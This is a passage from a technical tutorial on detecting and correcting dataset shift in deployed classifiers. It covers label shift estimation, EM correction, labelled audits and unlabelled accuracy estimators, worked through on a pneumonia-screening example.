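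For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class, which is 0.10 in the running example. The example classifier has a σ of about 0.089. The weak classifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.20 has a σ of 0.048, which makes the bound on the squared error 3.4 times as large as the example classifier's. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart at all, σ is zero and the method doesn't work. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ, which the operator can calculate from the reference set alone.

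The bound shows what the error depends on but is too loose for planning. It applies only if n exceeds 80 · log n / σ², which requires about 117,000 reference items in the running example. A practical alternative is to resample the reference set and the new batch many times, solve the equations each time and measure how much the answers vary.

### The expectation-maximisation method

Black box shift estimation with hard predictions ignores the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use them to estimate the new class frequencies and correct the scores at the same time. Their method is a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden information, here the classes of the new items, and updating the quantities that depend on it:

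1. Take the old class frequencies as a first guess at the new ones.
2. For each new item, multiply the score for every class by the ratio of that class's guessed new frequency to its old frequency. Divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these adjusted scores over all new items. The averages are the next guess at the class frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

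The "old frequencies" must be the class frequencies at which the classifier's scores are accurate. If developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class and didn't correct its scores afterwards, the old frequencies are 50% each, whatever the prevalence in the reference set.

To simplify the running example, suppose the classifier scores every flagged item 67% and every unflagged item 1.2%, the shares of each group that were positive at validation. When it flags 18% of a new batch, the average score is 12.9%, which replaces the initial guess of 10%. The next guesses are 14.4%, 14.9% and 15.2%, and they converge to 15.3%. With only two possible scores, the method gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen. It is more precise when the scores also separate obvious cases from doubtful ones.

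The final guess maximises the likelihood of the new data, at least locally, and this leads to a test of whether the proportions have changed. For each item, the operator adds up the original scores, each multiplied by its class's ratio of new to old frequency. The test statistic is

2 × Σ ln(this sum), over all new items

If the proportions have not changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 180 flags in 1,000 items with the two scores above, the statistic is 15.9, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Like Rogan–Gladen, this test assumes label shift. A significant result shows that some change in proportions fits the data better than no change, but a new scanner could also produce one.

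Saerens and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with two classes. They trained small neural networks on 500 items from each class and applied them to test sets of 1,000 items with different proportions. The results are averages over ten runs:

| True frequency | EM estimate | Confusion matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
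| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

The likelihood-ratio test was significant at the 1% level in every run where the proportions differed from 50%, and in no others. The corrections improved accuracy most after large shifts but slightly reduced it when there was no shift, so Saerens and colleagues advise applying them only when the test is significant. Lipton and colleagues give the same advice for their own correction.

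The comparison probably overstates EM's advantage. Saerens and colleagues calculated the confusion matrix on the training data, so its error rates were probably too low. That would pull the confusion-matrix estimates towards 50%, as happened here, and held-out data might have narrowed the gap. EM also has a weakness, which is that it needs the scores to be reasonably accurate probabilities. It estimated 14.7% for a true frequency of 10%, which is too high by almost half.

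On three medical data sets with a true frequency of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. The confusion matrix estimates, in the same order, were 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. Correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy by about nine percentage points for diabetes, about eight for liver disorders and less than one for breast cancer. The networks were trained on equal class sizes, so these gains come from a much larger shift than the one in the running example.

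Real batches often contain a few items that belong to no known class, such as an X-ray of a knee sent to a pneumonia model. If 2% of a batch were of this kind and the example classifier flagged all of them, Rogan–Gladen would give a prevalence of 12% instead of 10%. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) studies estimators designed to tolerate such contamination. They include the maximum likelihood estimate whenever it exists, so EM can compute one of them. Lecestre proves that the harm from contamination depends only on its share of the data, regardless of what the stray items look like. This is reassuring when the share is small, but less so when a scanner changes the images of many healthy patients.

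### Refuting label shift without labels

All of these methods produce an estimate whether or not the change is a label shift. Sometimes the estimate is impossible. If the classifier in the running example flags 3% of a batch, Rogan–Gladen gives a prevalence of −2.4%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

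The operator must first rule out chance as the cause of a low flag rate. Under label shift, the expected flag rate can't fall below the FPR of 5%, which it would reach if there were no positives left. At that rate, a batch of 100 items would have three or fewer flags 26% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 would have 30 or fewer only about 0.1% of the time. If the 5% is an estimate from 900 reference items, the second probability rises to about 2%, so the batch of 1,000 is weaker evidence against label shift.

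Some methods hide impossible estimates, so the operator should also look at the unclipped solution of the equations. Lipton and colleagues replace negative ratios with zero before retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for its errors. EM keeps its estimates between 0 and 1, so in the example with 3% of items flagged, its prevalence estimate would move towards zero.

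With two classes, this check rejects label shift only if the flag rate is below the FPR or above the TPR. In the running example, any rate from 5% to 90% passes, including the 18% caused by a doubled FPR. With more classes, the check can reject label shift in more ways, because under label shift the predicted frequencies must be a weighted average of the columns of the confusion matrix, with nonnegative weights.

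The scores provide a stricter check. The operator weights each reference item by its class's ratio of new to old frequency, which is 1.53 for positives and 0.94 for negatives in the running example. Under label shift, the weighted reference set should resemble the new data in every respect. The flag rates will match automatically because the weights were calculated from them, so the operator has to compare something else, such as the scores.

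Suppose 70% of positive items score above 0.8 and another 20% score between 0.5 and 0.8, while the figures for negative items are 1% and 4%. Suppose also that a new scanner doubles the FPR by raising the scores of some healthy patients to between 0.5 and 0.8. Per 1,000 items, the expected counts are:

| Score | At validation | Prevalence of 15.3% | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 79 | 116 | 79 |
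| 0.5 to 0.8 | 56 | 64 | 101 |
| Below 0.5 | 865 | 820 | 820 |

Both explanations give 180 flags, but the scanner would produce far fewer high scores than a rise in prevalence would. If the operator observed exactly the counts in the last column, a chi-squared test of the label shift explanation would give a statistic above 30, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.84.

Lipton and colleagues describe a more general version that uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. The check combines three averages:

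distance² = similarity within the weighted reference set + similarity within the new data − 2 × similarity between the two

If label shift holds and the estimated weights are accurate, the distance should be no larger than sampling error can explain. The operator can set the threshold by drawing artificial batches from the reference set in the estimated new proportions and repeating the whole calculation, including the weights, for each batch. This shows how large the distance gets when label shift holds.

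The kernel can compare scores, features or raw inputs, and the choice affects what a failed check means. A scanner that makes every image slightly brighter might cause a check on pixels to fail even though the classifier's TPR and FPR haven't changed. The label shift assumption would then be false, but the prevalence estimate would still be correct. A check on scores is closer to what the operator needs to know.

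### What passing the check does not prove

A check without labels can reject label shift but cannot confirm it. Suppose the new scanner has a fault that makes 5.9% of healthy patients look exactly like patients with pneumonia. The FPR doubles to 10%, and only half of the flagged patients are ill. But the new images have the same distribution as they would if the prevalence had risen to 15.3%, so even a larger batch or a more sensitive kernel would not distinguish the fault from a real rise in prevalence.

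A small batch may also pass because it contains too little data to reveal a mismatch. To draw the stronger conclusion that the classifier still works, the clinic needs either labels or a reason to believe that the appearance of each class hasn't changed. For example, it might know that its equipment and the way patients reach the clinic are the same, and that laboratories report an outbreak.

Labels make a direct test of label shift possible. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, present DetectShift, which tests separately for changes in the inputs, the class proportions, the inputs within each class and the correct answers for given inputs. To test whether the inputs within each class have changed, it works roughly as follows:

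1. Mark every labelled item as old or new, and set some items aside for testing.
2. Train a second classifier on the rest to tell old items from new ones, using both the input and the true class.
3. Convert its outputs into a measure of how much the joint distribution of inputs and classes has changed, and subtract the part due to the class proportions.
4. Shuffle the old and new marks among the test items of each true class and recalculate the measure. Repeat this many times.

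If the inputs within each class have not changed, the "old" and "new" marks are interchangeable among items of the same class. A measure larger than nearly all of those computed after shuffling the marks within each class is therefore evidence against label shift. The shuffling preserves the number of old and new items in every class, so a change in prevalence can't cause a false alarm. The test for a change in the correct answers is less reliable, because it requires a model of those answers and its false alarm rate is only approximately right.

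In one experiment, Polo and colleagues changed only the class proportions in two image collections and a set of product reviews. Their tests detected changes in the proportions and in the inputs overall, and correctly detected no change in the inputs within each class. The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited because it needs labelled new data. It also needs enough new items of each class, so a clinic with three confirmed pneumonia patients would learn very little about whether pneumonia now looks different.

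### The labelled audit

A much simpler way to choose between the two explanations of the 18% flag rate is to count the true positives in a random sample of 50 flagged items. Precision is 76% if the prevalence has risen and 50% if the FPR has doubled, so about 38 of the 50 should be positive in the first case and 25 in the second. Suppose the operator decides beforehand to accept the higher prevalence if at least 32 are positive. Chance alone would then lead to the wrong conclusion about 3% of the time if the FPR has doubled and about 2% of the time if the prevalence has risen.

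Checking the items one at a time often takes fewer labels. Each positive item multiplies the evidence for a higher prevalence by 0.76/0.50, or about 1.5, and each negative item multiplies it by 0.24/0.50, or about 0.48. The operator stops when the product reaches 20 or falls to 1/20. Each kind of mistake then has a probability of at most 5%, by the betting argument from the previous section. The audit takes about 20 labels on average.

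Small samples work because the two explanations predict very different results. But in the earlier example of covariate shift, precision was about 72%, and telling this apart from 76% would take roughly 800 labels. The operator may not need to tell them apart, because accuracy in that example was 93.5%, within two points of the original. It is more useful to check whether the error rates have left the tolerated range.

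Flagged items contain no information about missed positives. In the first section's example with a prevalence of 15.3%, a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.086, about 5.6% of unflagged items are positive, compared with 1.9% if TPR and FPR have not changed. Telling these two cases apart with error probabilities of 3% to 5% takes about 300 labelled unflagged items.

Samples from both groups are enough to fill in the confusion matrix again. If 38 of 50 flagged items and 6 of 300 unflagged ones turn out to be positive, then:

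- the prevalence is 0.18 × 0.76 + 0.82 × 0.02 = 15.3%
- the TPR is 0.18 × 0.76 / 0.153 = 89%
- the FPR is 0.18 × 0.24 / 0.847 = 5.1%

These results are consistent with label shift, but the TPR estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six missed positives. Given chance variation in that number alone, the TPR could be from about 80% to 96%. The operator can reduce the uncertainty by sampling more heavily from unflagged items with fairly high scores, where most missed positives should be, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

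The sample must be random within each group. Reviewers should not see the classifier's answers, which might influence them, and should use the same definitions as the people who labelled the reference set. To check that the definitions match, the operator can mix in some old reference items. If the reviewers' labels for these items differ from the original ones, the labelling standard has changed, which is easy to mistake for concept shift.

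An audit can also test whether a proposed correction is worth making. Choi compares the probabilities that the corrected and original scores assign to each label as it arrives. For an item with a score of 0.5, the correction for a prevalence of 15.3% raises the score to 0.62. A positive label then multiplies the evidence for the correction by 1.24, and a negative label multiplies it by 0.76. The operator must choose the correction in advance, using separate data. Success means the corrected scores predict better than the original ones, so a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size may also succeed.

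This comparison needs more labels than choosing between the two explanations, because the correction changes the predictions only slightly. With the simplified two-score classifier, precision is 76% with the correction and 67% without it, so confirming the correction would take about 130 labelled flagged items.

### Choosing a remedy

The right response depends on what the audit finds:

| Finding | Usual response |
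|---|---|
| Prevalence has changed, TPR and FPR have held | Reweight the scores and review the threshold |
| The mix of inputs has changed, correct answers have not | Update the expected frequencies, or retrain with reweighted data if errors have increased |
| One source or group causes the extra errors | Repair the feed, or retrain and suspend the classifier for that group |
| The correct answer for the same input has changed | Relabel recent data and retrain |
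| Errors exceed the tolerance and nobody can explain or fix them | Withdraw the classifier |

If only the prevalence has changed, the operator can correct the scores with step 2 of the EM method, without retraining. An original score of 0.38 then becomes 0.5, so keeping the decision threshold at 0.5 flags more items. This improves expected accuracy if the scores are good, but overworked staff may prefer a higher threshold. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each training example by its class's ratio. This takes more work but lets more of the classifier adapt than just its threshold.

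The same correction does harm if the real cause is a faulty scanner. The classifier already flags some healthy patients by mistake, and the correction would raise their scores and lead it to flag more healthy patients. An operator who hasn't confirmed label shift should therefore be cautious about automatic correction.

Changing the threshold can be a stopgap when the false positives have moderate scores. In the scanner example above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce the FPR from 10% to 1% and increase precision from 50% to 89%. But it would also reduce the TPR from 90% to 70%, which triples the number of missed patients. A clinic could reasonably prefer the false alarms until someone repairs the scanner.

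Reweighting can also help with covariate shift, but the weights then depend on the inputs instead of the classes. Polo and colleagues mixed images from another collection of handwritten digits into MNIST. Their tests detected changes in the inputs, both overall and within each class, but no clear change in the class proportions or in the correct answers for given inputs. A correction for prevalence would therefore have been the wrong remedy. They instead gave more weight to training images that resembled the new ones, and the resulting classifier predicted the new digits better.

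Sometimes a class looks different because the mix within it has changed. For example, a pneumonia outbreak might consist mostly of viral cases, while the reference cases were mostly bacterial. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses and estimating their new proportions from unlabelled data, assuming nothing else has changed. This extends label shift correction to a common violation of its assumptions, but it can't handle a kind of pneumonia absent from the reference data.

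Retraining is necessary when the correct answers themselves have changed, because the old labels follow the old rule however they are weighted. Retraining takes time and many more labels than the audit, but the operator can often keep using the classifier in the meantime where it still works. If all the extra errors come from one scanner, for example, doctors can read that scanner's images themselves and leave the rest to the classifier. Withdrawing the classifier completely is appropriate when the operator can't isolate the failures and they do more harm than the remaining correct predictions do good.

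## Estimating how far accuracy has fallen

A labelled audit directly measures how many errors a classifier now makes. Without labels, the operator can only estimate accuracy from the inputs and the classifier's outputs, and every such estimate depends on an assumption.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled new data without assuming some limit on how the new data differ from the old. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 new items. Its accuracy is 100% if every item belongs to its predicted class and 0% if none does, yet the inputs, predictions and scores can be identical in both cases. A formula that uses only these gives the same estimate for both, so it is badly wrong for at least one. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier proofs that such a limit is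 necessary.

If we assume covariate shift, the range of possible accuracies narrows, because the classifier's performance on the labelled reference items then shows how well it handles similar new ones. But as Lu and colleagues point out, this assumption helps little with inputs the training data does not cover, such as images from a scanner unlike any the developers had.

### When the true class frequencies are known

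Sometimes an operator knows how common each class is without knowing the class of any item. A disease registry may publish the share of patients with each diagnosis, or a factory may mix a fixed number of faulty parts into a test batch. The gap between these true frequencies and those the classifier predicts sets a minimum for its error rate.

Write pⱼ for the predicted frequency of class j and qⱼ for its true frequency. If pⱼ is larger than qⱼ, the classifier has assigned more items to the class than belong there. Even if it has found every true member, the excess pⱼ − qⱼ consists of errors. Each item has only one predicted class, so adding up the excesses doesn't count any error twice:

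error rate ≥ Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ), summed over the classes where pⱼ > qⱼ

Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall in the other classes. The minimum is therefore half the sum of all absolute differences:

error rate ≥ ½ · Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|, summed over all classes

Suppose a registry gives the true frequencies for 1,000 patients:

| Class | True frequency | Predicted frequency | Difference |
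|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| Viral pneumonia | 8% | 20% | +12 points |

Half of 10 + 2 + 12 is 12, so the error rate is at least 12%. It is exactly 12% if the classifier finds all 80 viral cases and its only mistakes are to call 100 healthy and 20 bacterial patients viral. But the same totals fit a classifier that gets only 660 healthy, 70 bacterial and 50 viral patients right, which is an error rate of 22%. Errors that cancel out don't raise the bound, so it would be zero if the classifier completely swapped two equally common classes.

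With two classes, the missing part has a simple form. False positives push the flag rate above the prevalence and missed positives pull it below, so

error rate = |r − π| + 2 × (the smaller of the two kinds of error)

where both kinds are shares of all items. Suppose hospital records confirm that exactly 10% of the patients in the running example's new batch are ill, while the classifier flags 18%. The error rate is then at least 8%. It was 5.5% at validation, so accuracy has fallen by at least 2.5 points, which is more than the two-point tolerance. The operator has shown that the shift is harmful without labelling a single item. The actual error rate is 10% if the FPR has doubled, but the two frequencies alone would allow anything up to 28%, which would mean that every flag is false and every ill patient missed.

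This conclusion depends on an up-to-date prevalence. If the 10% came from last year's records and the prevalence had since risen to 15.3%, the correct bound would be only 2.7%, which is no evidence of harm. If the 10% describes the wider population rather than this particular batch, the batch's prevalence may also differ from it by chance. Allowing for that in a batch of 1,000 items gives a 95% lower limit of about 6% for the error rate.

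Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, go from a bound to an estimate by adding an assumption about the errors. They treat the classifier's error rates as unknowns and choose the values that make the observed predictions most likely, given the known class frequencies. In the simplest version, the classifier is right with the same probability θ whatever the true class. With two classes, the flag rate is then θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π), and solving for θ gives

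θ = (r + π − 1) / (2π − 1)

For a flag rate of 18% and a prevalence of 10%, the formula gives θ = 90%. This is exactly right if the FPR has doubled from 5% to 10%, because the classifier is then correct on 90% of both classes. At validation, it was correct on 90% of positives and 95% of negatives, so its true accuracy was 94.5%, but the formula gives 95.6%. The formula fails if half of all items are positive, because the flag rate is then 50% for any θ.

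The method can also use the predictions of several classifiers at once, including how often they agree. Its basic form assumes that the classifiers err independently within each class. Networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which the method would then count as correct answers.

### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

When the true class frequencies are unknown, the oldest way to estimate accuracy is to average the classifier's confidence over the new items, where confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. This assumes the scores are calibrated on the new data, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lu and colleagues report that this method and several of its successors often underestimate the error rate, sometimes by a large margin, because classifiers become overconfident on unfamiliar data.

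Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021. They start from the accuracy at validation and subtract the fall in average confidence since then, which removes any overconfidence that was already there. In 2022, Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. On labelled validation data, find the threshold that makes the share of items with higher confidence equal to the accuracy.
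2. On the new data, use the share of items above this threshold as the estimate of accuracy.

For the classifier in the running example, 94.5% of validation items would lie above the threshold. If 91% of new items did, the estimated accuracy would be 91%. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the relation between the threshold and accuracy has to hold for the new data.

Average confidence can't be used to choose between the two explanations for the 18% flag rate. The simplified classifier from the previous section assigns a confidence of 67% to flagged items and 98.8% to unflagged ones. The average therefore falls from 94.5% to 93.1% whether accuracy is 94.2% or 90.0%.

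### Predictions that collapse onto a few classes

A classifier with many classes often fails in a recognisable way. The new inputs look more alike to it than they should, so it assigns most of them to a few classes and neglects the rest. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, call the opposite of this dispersity, which means how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. They measure it with the entropy of the predicted frequencies:

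entropy = −Σ pⱼ · ln pⱼ, summed over all classes

The entropy of the predicted class frequencies is 1.39 nats when four classes are equally common. It drops to 0.94 nats if 70% of predictions fall into one class and 10% into each of the others.

They tested the idea on ImageNet-C, which consists of 95 damaged copies of the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies cover 19 kinds of damage, such as blur or low contrast, at five strengths. For each of four networks, the rank correlation between dispersity and accuracy was above 0.95, where 1 means both measures rank the copies in the same order. Predicted class counts alone were therefore enough to estimate roughly how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy.

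Their main method, the nuclear norm, combines dispersity with confidence:

1. Write the predicted probabilities in a table P with one row for each of the n items and one column for each of the k classes.
2. Calculate the table's singular values, which measure how far its rows spread out in different directions, and add them up.
3. Divide the sum by √(min(n, k) · n), so that the highest possible score is 1.

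With ten classes and many items, the formula gives these scores:

| Predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully confident, evenly spread | 1.00 |
| Fully confident, half in one class and the rest evenly spread | 0.89 |
| Fully confident, all in one class | 0.32 |
| Every class has a probability of 10% for every item | 0.10 |

To convert the score into an estimate of accuracy, an operator can damage copies of the labelled validation data in many ways, calculate the score and accuracy for each copy, and fit a line to the results. The operator can then use the line to estimate accuracy on new data from their score. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues found that real data sets, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions, lay close to the line fitted to damaged images.

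They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. These are averages over the networks they tested on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| ATC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.727 |
| Average confidence | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.677 |

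The low averages for birds come largely from one network, a ResNet-101, on which ATC reached only 0.351 and the nuclear norm 0.987.

The damage ranged from slight to severe, and with such a wide spread, an R² this high can occur even when individual estimates are off by a few points. If the accuracies in such an experiment had a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.98 would leave a typical error of 2.8 points. The method can tell a working classifier from a badly damaged one, but it may not be precise enough for a two-point tolerance.

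### Matching predictions to an assumed class distribution

Lu and colleagues compare the predictions with a specific set of class frequencies, usually those in the labelled validation data. They borrow the method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible:

1. Make one label for each new item, in the same class proportions as the validation data.
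2. Match every item with one label. The cost of a match is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to that class.
3. Find the matching with the lowest total cost. The average cost per item is the estimated error rate.

If each item could take its most probable class, the estimated error would equal the estimate from average confidence. But the labels must keep the assumed proportions, so some items have to take a less probable class. The estimated error is therefore never lower than the estimate from average confidence.

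In the running example, 18% of items have a flag but only 10% of the labels are positive. The flagged items with positive labels cost 0.33 each, the other flagged items have to take negative labels at a cost of 0.67, and the unflagged items cost about 0.012. The average is 9.6%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90.4%. The estimates so far are:

| | Prevalence rises to 15.3% | FPR doubles |
|---|---|---|
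| True accuracy | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| Average confidence | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, assuming a prevalence of 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Optimal transport, assuming a prevalence of 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Every method gives the same estimate in both columns because the unlabelled data are the same. The two methods that assume an unchanged prevalence are nearly exact when that assumption holds, but overestimate the error rate by about four percentage points when it doesn't. Optimal transport also slightly overestimated the error rate at validation, giving 6.7% instead of 5.5%, because the classifier already flagged more patients than were ill.

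Lu and colleagues tested their method on eleven image and text datasets, which covered artificial corruption, new subgroups and natural shifts. A variant called COTT, which applies a learned threshold to the matching costs instead of averaging them, had estimation errors up to three times smaller than those of earlier methods. Lu and colleagues consider it natural to assume that class proportions stay stable, and they say this fits most real shifts. That may be true of their benchmarks, but a clinic that sees a sudden rise in pneumonia diagnoses has good reason to doubt that the assumption holds for its own data.

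The operator can use different proportions in step 1 if they come from a registry. Using the prevalence estimated under label shift would be circular, because that estimate assumes that the classifier's TPR and FPR haven't changed.

### How unbalanced classes mislead these scores

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve scores on CIFAR-10, birds and two sets of damaged ImageNet images. One of them uses only the predicted class counts and measures their distance from an even distribution. This is the lower bound from the three-class example, with equal frequencies in place of known ones. The average R² values were:

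| Score | What it uses | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and spread | 0.984 |
| Optimal transport | Confidence and spread | 0.971 |
| Distance of class counts from even | Counts only | 0.935 |
| ATC | Confidence only | 0.891 |
| Average confidence | Confidence only | 0.863 |

On average, counting classes did better than measuring confidence, although ATC did best on one of the two ImageNet sets. But the original images in these collections are spread evenly or almost evenly over the classes, so uneven predictions had to include errors. When the 2025 study also made some classes rarer than others, the scores based only on counts performed poorly at every level of imbalance, even the mildest, where the rarest class was 80% as common as the most common one. The nuclear norm and optimal transport, here with an even distribution as the reference, became unreliable when this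 ratio fell below 40%. Average confidence still tracked accuracy at every level.

In the running example the ratio is 11%, and for the pneumonia model it is 0.1%. The nuclear norm can even move in the wrong direction. If the classifier in the running example were fully confident in every prediction, its score would be 0.92 at a flag rate of 13.5% and 0.94 at 18%. The score rises because the predictions are more evenly split between the classes, and the rise would look like an improvement even if the FPR had doubled.

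Deng and colleagues ranked 66 models on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images with 182 classes, some far more common than others. The entropy of the average predicted probabilities had a rank correlation of −0.42 with performance, so models that spread their predictions more evenly across classes tended to perform worse. The rank correlation was 0.91 for average confidence and 0.88 for the nuclear norm. On microscope images of possible tumours, it was 0.19 for average confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. The score that best tracks performance on one task may therefore not be the best on another.

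Both studies suggest comparing predictions with the expected class frequencies instead of an even distribution. This removes the bias against rare classes as long as those frequencies are still accurate.

### Testing whether the loss is tolerable

An operator may not need an exact accuracy, only good evidence that it hasn't fallen by more than the tolerance. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for this:

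1. On labelled held-out data, train a simple model to predict whether the classifier is right about an item. It uses twelve signals, such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its two most probable classes.
2. Apply this model to separate test data and to the new data. The average predicted probability of being right is the estimated accuracy of each.
3. Test whether the estimate for the new data is at most m points below the one for the test data, where m is the tolerance.

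The answer is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". A small batch usually gives "inconclusive", so the operator can't mistake a lack of evidence for a sign that the classifier works, which can happen with an ordinary shift test.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite photographs, online comments and images of cells, with m set to zero. On satellite photographs from later years or other regions, 91.9% of its decisions were correct, and it wrongly declared classifiers suitable at a rate of 1.8%, below the intended 5%. Across nearly 29,000 runs on satellite photographs, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. These runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because they reuse 46 batches of new data and three trained networks. The filter was also strict, approving more than 80% of classifiers only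 where accuracy was at least three points higher on the new data than on the test data.

The guarantee behind the test requires the predicted probabilities of being right to be calibrated on the new data, or a known error in them. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring this error on a small labelled sample from time to time:

adjusted tolerance = m + overestimate on the test data − overestimate on the new data

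If the model overestimates accuracy by one point on the test data and three on the new data, a tolerance of two points shrinks to zero. But an accuracy of around 90% measured with 300 labels has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the uncertainty in the correction may be nearly as large as the tolerance. The correction is also useful only if the operator can reuse it for later batches, since otherwise the operator might as well use the labels to measure accuracy directly. Pouget and colleagues made no such correction in their main experiments.

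They state that the filter doesn't cover label shift. It could also miss the doubled FPR in the running example. If its only signal were the simplified classifier's confidence, it would estimate a fall of 1.4 points. With 10,000 items in each sample, it would label the classifier suitable at a two-point tolerance, although accuracy had fallen by 4.5 points.

### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data equally well. If these models give different answers for new inputs, the training data didn't settle what the right answer is, and the model in use may be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. Training and comparing thousands of networks would take too long, so they use one network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores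 for each item:

1. Draw a random batch from held-out data and sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it.
2. For each set, calculate the share of items on which it differs from the network's normal prediction, and record the largest share.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. Do the same for a new batch of equal size, and raise an alarm if its largest share is higher than in, say, 90% of the held-out batches.

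The operator doesn't need to keep the training data, which can be an advantage with medical records. However, the result is only an alarm and doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other detectors on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, CIFAR-10.1, which is a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tumour images from another hospital. All tests had an intended false alarm rate of 10%. The detection rates were:

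| Shift | Items | Black box shift detection | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tumour images | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| Tumour images | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, black box shift detection, which tests the classifier's predictions, detected the shift no more often than it would raise a false alarm. The new images contain the same kinds of object and closely resemble the old ones, so the distribution of outputs barely changes even though the network makes more mistakes. Both methods based on disagreement did far better. With 200 items, D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time.

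These results probably overstate D3M's performance. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for their high detection rate on these same shifts, which an operator can't know in advance. They also counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%. An operator could apply the same filter before deployment, but would have to retrain whenever a run failed. Even among the runs that passed, the detection rate for 50 heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

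D3M's advantage was clearest when a shift did no harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on older records from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years, up to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they instead trained a network on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients over 85, its performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change. That was an easy case, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

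The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M. They assume that the correct answer for each input hasn't changed and that the new inputs aren't too different from the old ones. Even then, D3M misses some harmful shifts. If the largest possible disagreement is no higher on the new data than on the old, the chance of an alarm stays close to the false alarm rate however many items the operator collects. Nguyen and colleagues show that a more accurate network makes this less likely, because it lowers the largest possible disagreement on the old data.

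A more accurate network would not help with the faulty scanner from the previous section, which makes some healthy patients look exactly like patients with pneumonia. Every good model would make the same mistake and classify those patients as ill.

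## Shifts that leave the counts almost unchanged

A monitor that counts predictions can miss a shift because the change in the counts is too small to distinguish from chance, a problem that more data solves. More data does not help if the counts stay the same while the classifier gets worse. An operator who has had no alarms for a year needs to know which changes the monitor had enough data to detect and which it could never have detected.

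### How much data a small change takes

Suppose the operator knows the expected flag rate r exactly and tests a batch of n items at the 5% level. The batch's flag rate has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), and the operator raises an alarm if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from r. If the true rate has moved by δ, the batch's rate varies around r + δ instead. It passes the alarm limit 80% of the time if r + δ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, so

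δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(r(1 − r)/n)

Solving for n gives the batch size for 80% power:

n ≈ 7.85 · r(1 − r) / δ²

For 90% power, the factor is 10.5 instead of 7.85. Because δ is squared, a change half as large takes four times as much data. These are the figures for the running example at 1,000 items a day:

| Change from 13.5% | Items needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 450 | Half a day |
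| 1 point | 9,200 | 9 days |
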